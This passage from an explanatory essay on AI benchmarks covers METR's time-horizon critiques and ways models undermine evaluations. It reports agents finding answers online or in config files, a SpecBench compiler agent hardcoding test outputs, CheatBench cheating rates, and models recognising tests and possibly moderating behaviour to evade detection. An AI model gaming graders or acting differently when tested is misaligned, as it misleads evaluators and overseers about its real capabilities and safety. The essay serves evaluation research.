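METR's time horizon has attracted the same kind of criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that its tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. He relies largely on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, software must be able to score every task, no task requires working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models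 handle much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. His comparison includes little data from Anthropic, another leading developer, which hasn't published comparable figures.

METR has begun to add tasks that software can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers judged AI evaluations that models had designed for one new task and considered none of them useful. Progress on the programming tasks remained exponential. A suite limited to automatically scored tasks would have shown this progress but not the poor results on evaluation design.

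### Models that work on the grader

Developers train pedestrian detectors towards a grader too, by fitting them to labels, but a detector only receives an image and returns boxes, so it can't open the file that contains the labels. A language model acting as an agent can read files, search the web and run programs, and it may find the answer that way. In the Northwestern experiments, one agent found the original fix online within its first four actions, and another read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch.

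Training can make this more likely. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for passing an automatic check. This also rewards any shortcut that passes the check. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes an extreme case from a study called SpecBench. An agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code, produced 2,900 lines that stored the expected output for each known test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

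Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, measures this with the CheatBench benchmark. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model, and 75% or more for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating. METR also warns that the wording of a task affects cheating rates, so these rates apply to models under particular instructions.

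### Models that recognise a test

A test prompt may look different from a real user's, and a language model can respond to the difference, whereas a person crossing the road in front of the shuttle looks much the same whether or not an assessor is watching. GPT-5.2's reasoning about the `edit_only` problem included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and warns in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations.

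A statistical bound from testing may not hold in real use if the model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in none of 3,000 test conversations. By the zero-failure bound, its rate would be below 1 in 1,000. But if the model is more careful in conversations that look like tests, and only 1% of real conversations do, the bound applies only to that 1%.

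These observations don't show how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, since a model can notice a test and still answer as it would have anyway. But the possibility of a change makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. Testers can't settle this by running more prompts, and METR thinks they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

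### Where the gap is smaller

Some tasks given to language models do have a complete specification. The SymPy function that missed a solution is one. For a version that should return every solution, an engineer could write

x is in the output exactly when 0 ≤ x < p and p divides xⁿ − a

for all whole numbers a, n and p in a stated range. This covers every input and excludes the reported error. If a model supplied a proof that its code satisfies the statement, a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules, could confirm it without any hidden tests. The same is true of mathematical theorems. A checker will accept an argument that no person would have thought of, whereas the tests for pylint-4551 rejected a repair over the name of a function.

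The engineer still has to state the right theorem, which includes deciding whether p must be prime. SymPy's developers had extended their function to composite numbers in the same change, but the benchmark's problem description didn't mention this. Writing the specification would have forced someone to settle the point. There is no comparable statement of what makes a diagram useful or advice about a marriage good.

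For those tasks, developers can improve the tests. OpenAI recommends having experts write new problems privately, as in its benchmark GDPval, where trained reviewers also grade the solutions. This is expensive, but it makes it much less likely that a model has seen the answers. Refreshing a test set has the same advantage but makes new results harder to compare with old ones. When METR updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR thinks the new tasks likely reflect a slightly different trend.

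Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. With this, a reader could have seen the problem with `get_annotation` before February 2026. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, also considers them broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

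Written rules of behaviour help as well, because reviewers can check the suite against them for rules that no evaluation covers. In early 2025, such a check would have shown that sycophancy was not covered. Testing for sycophancy requires a grader who can tell flattery from deserved praise. If the model calls a user's business plan excellent, the grader has to know whether the plan is good.
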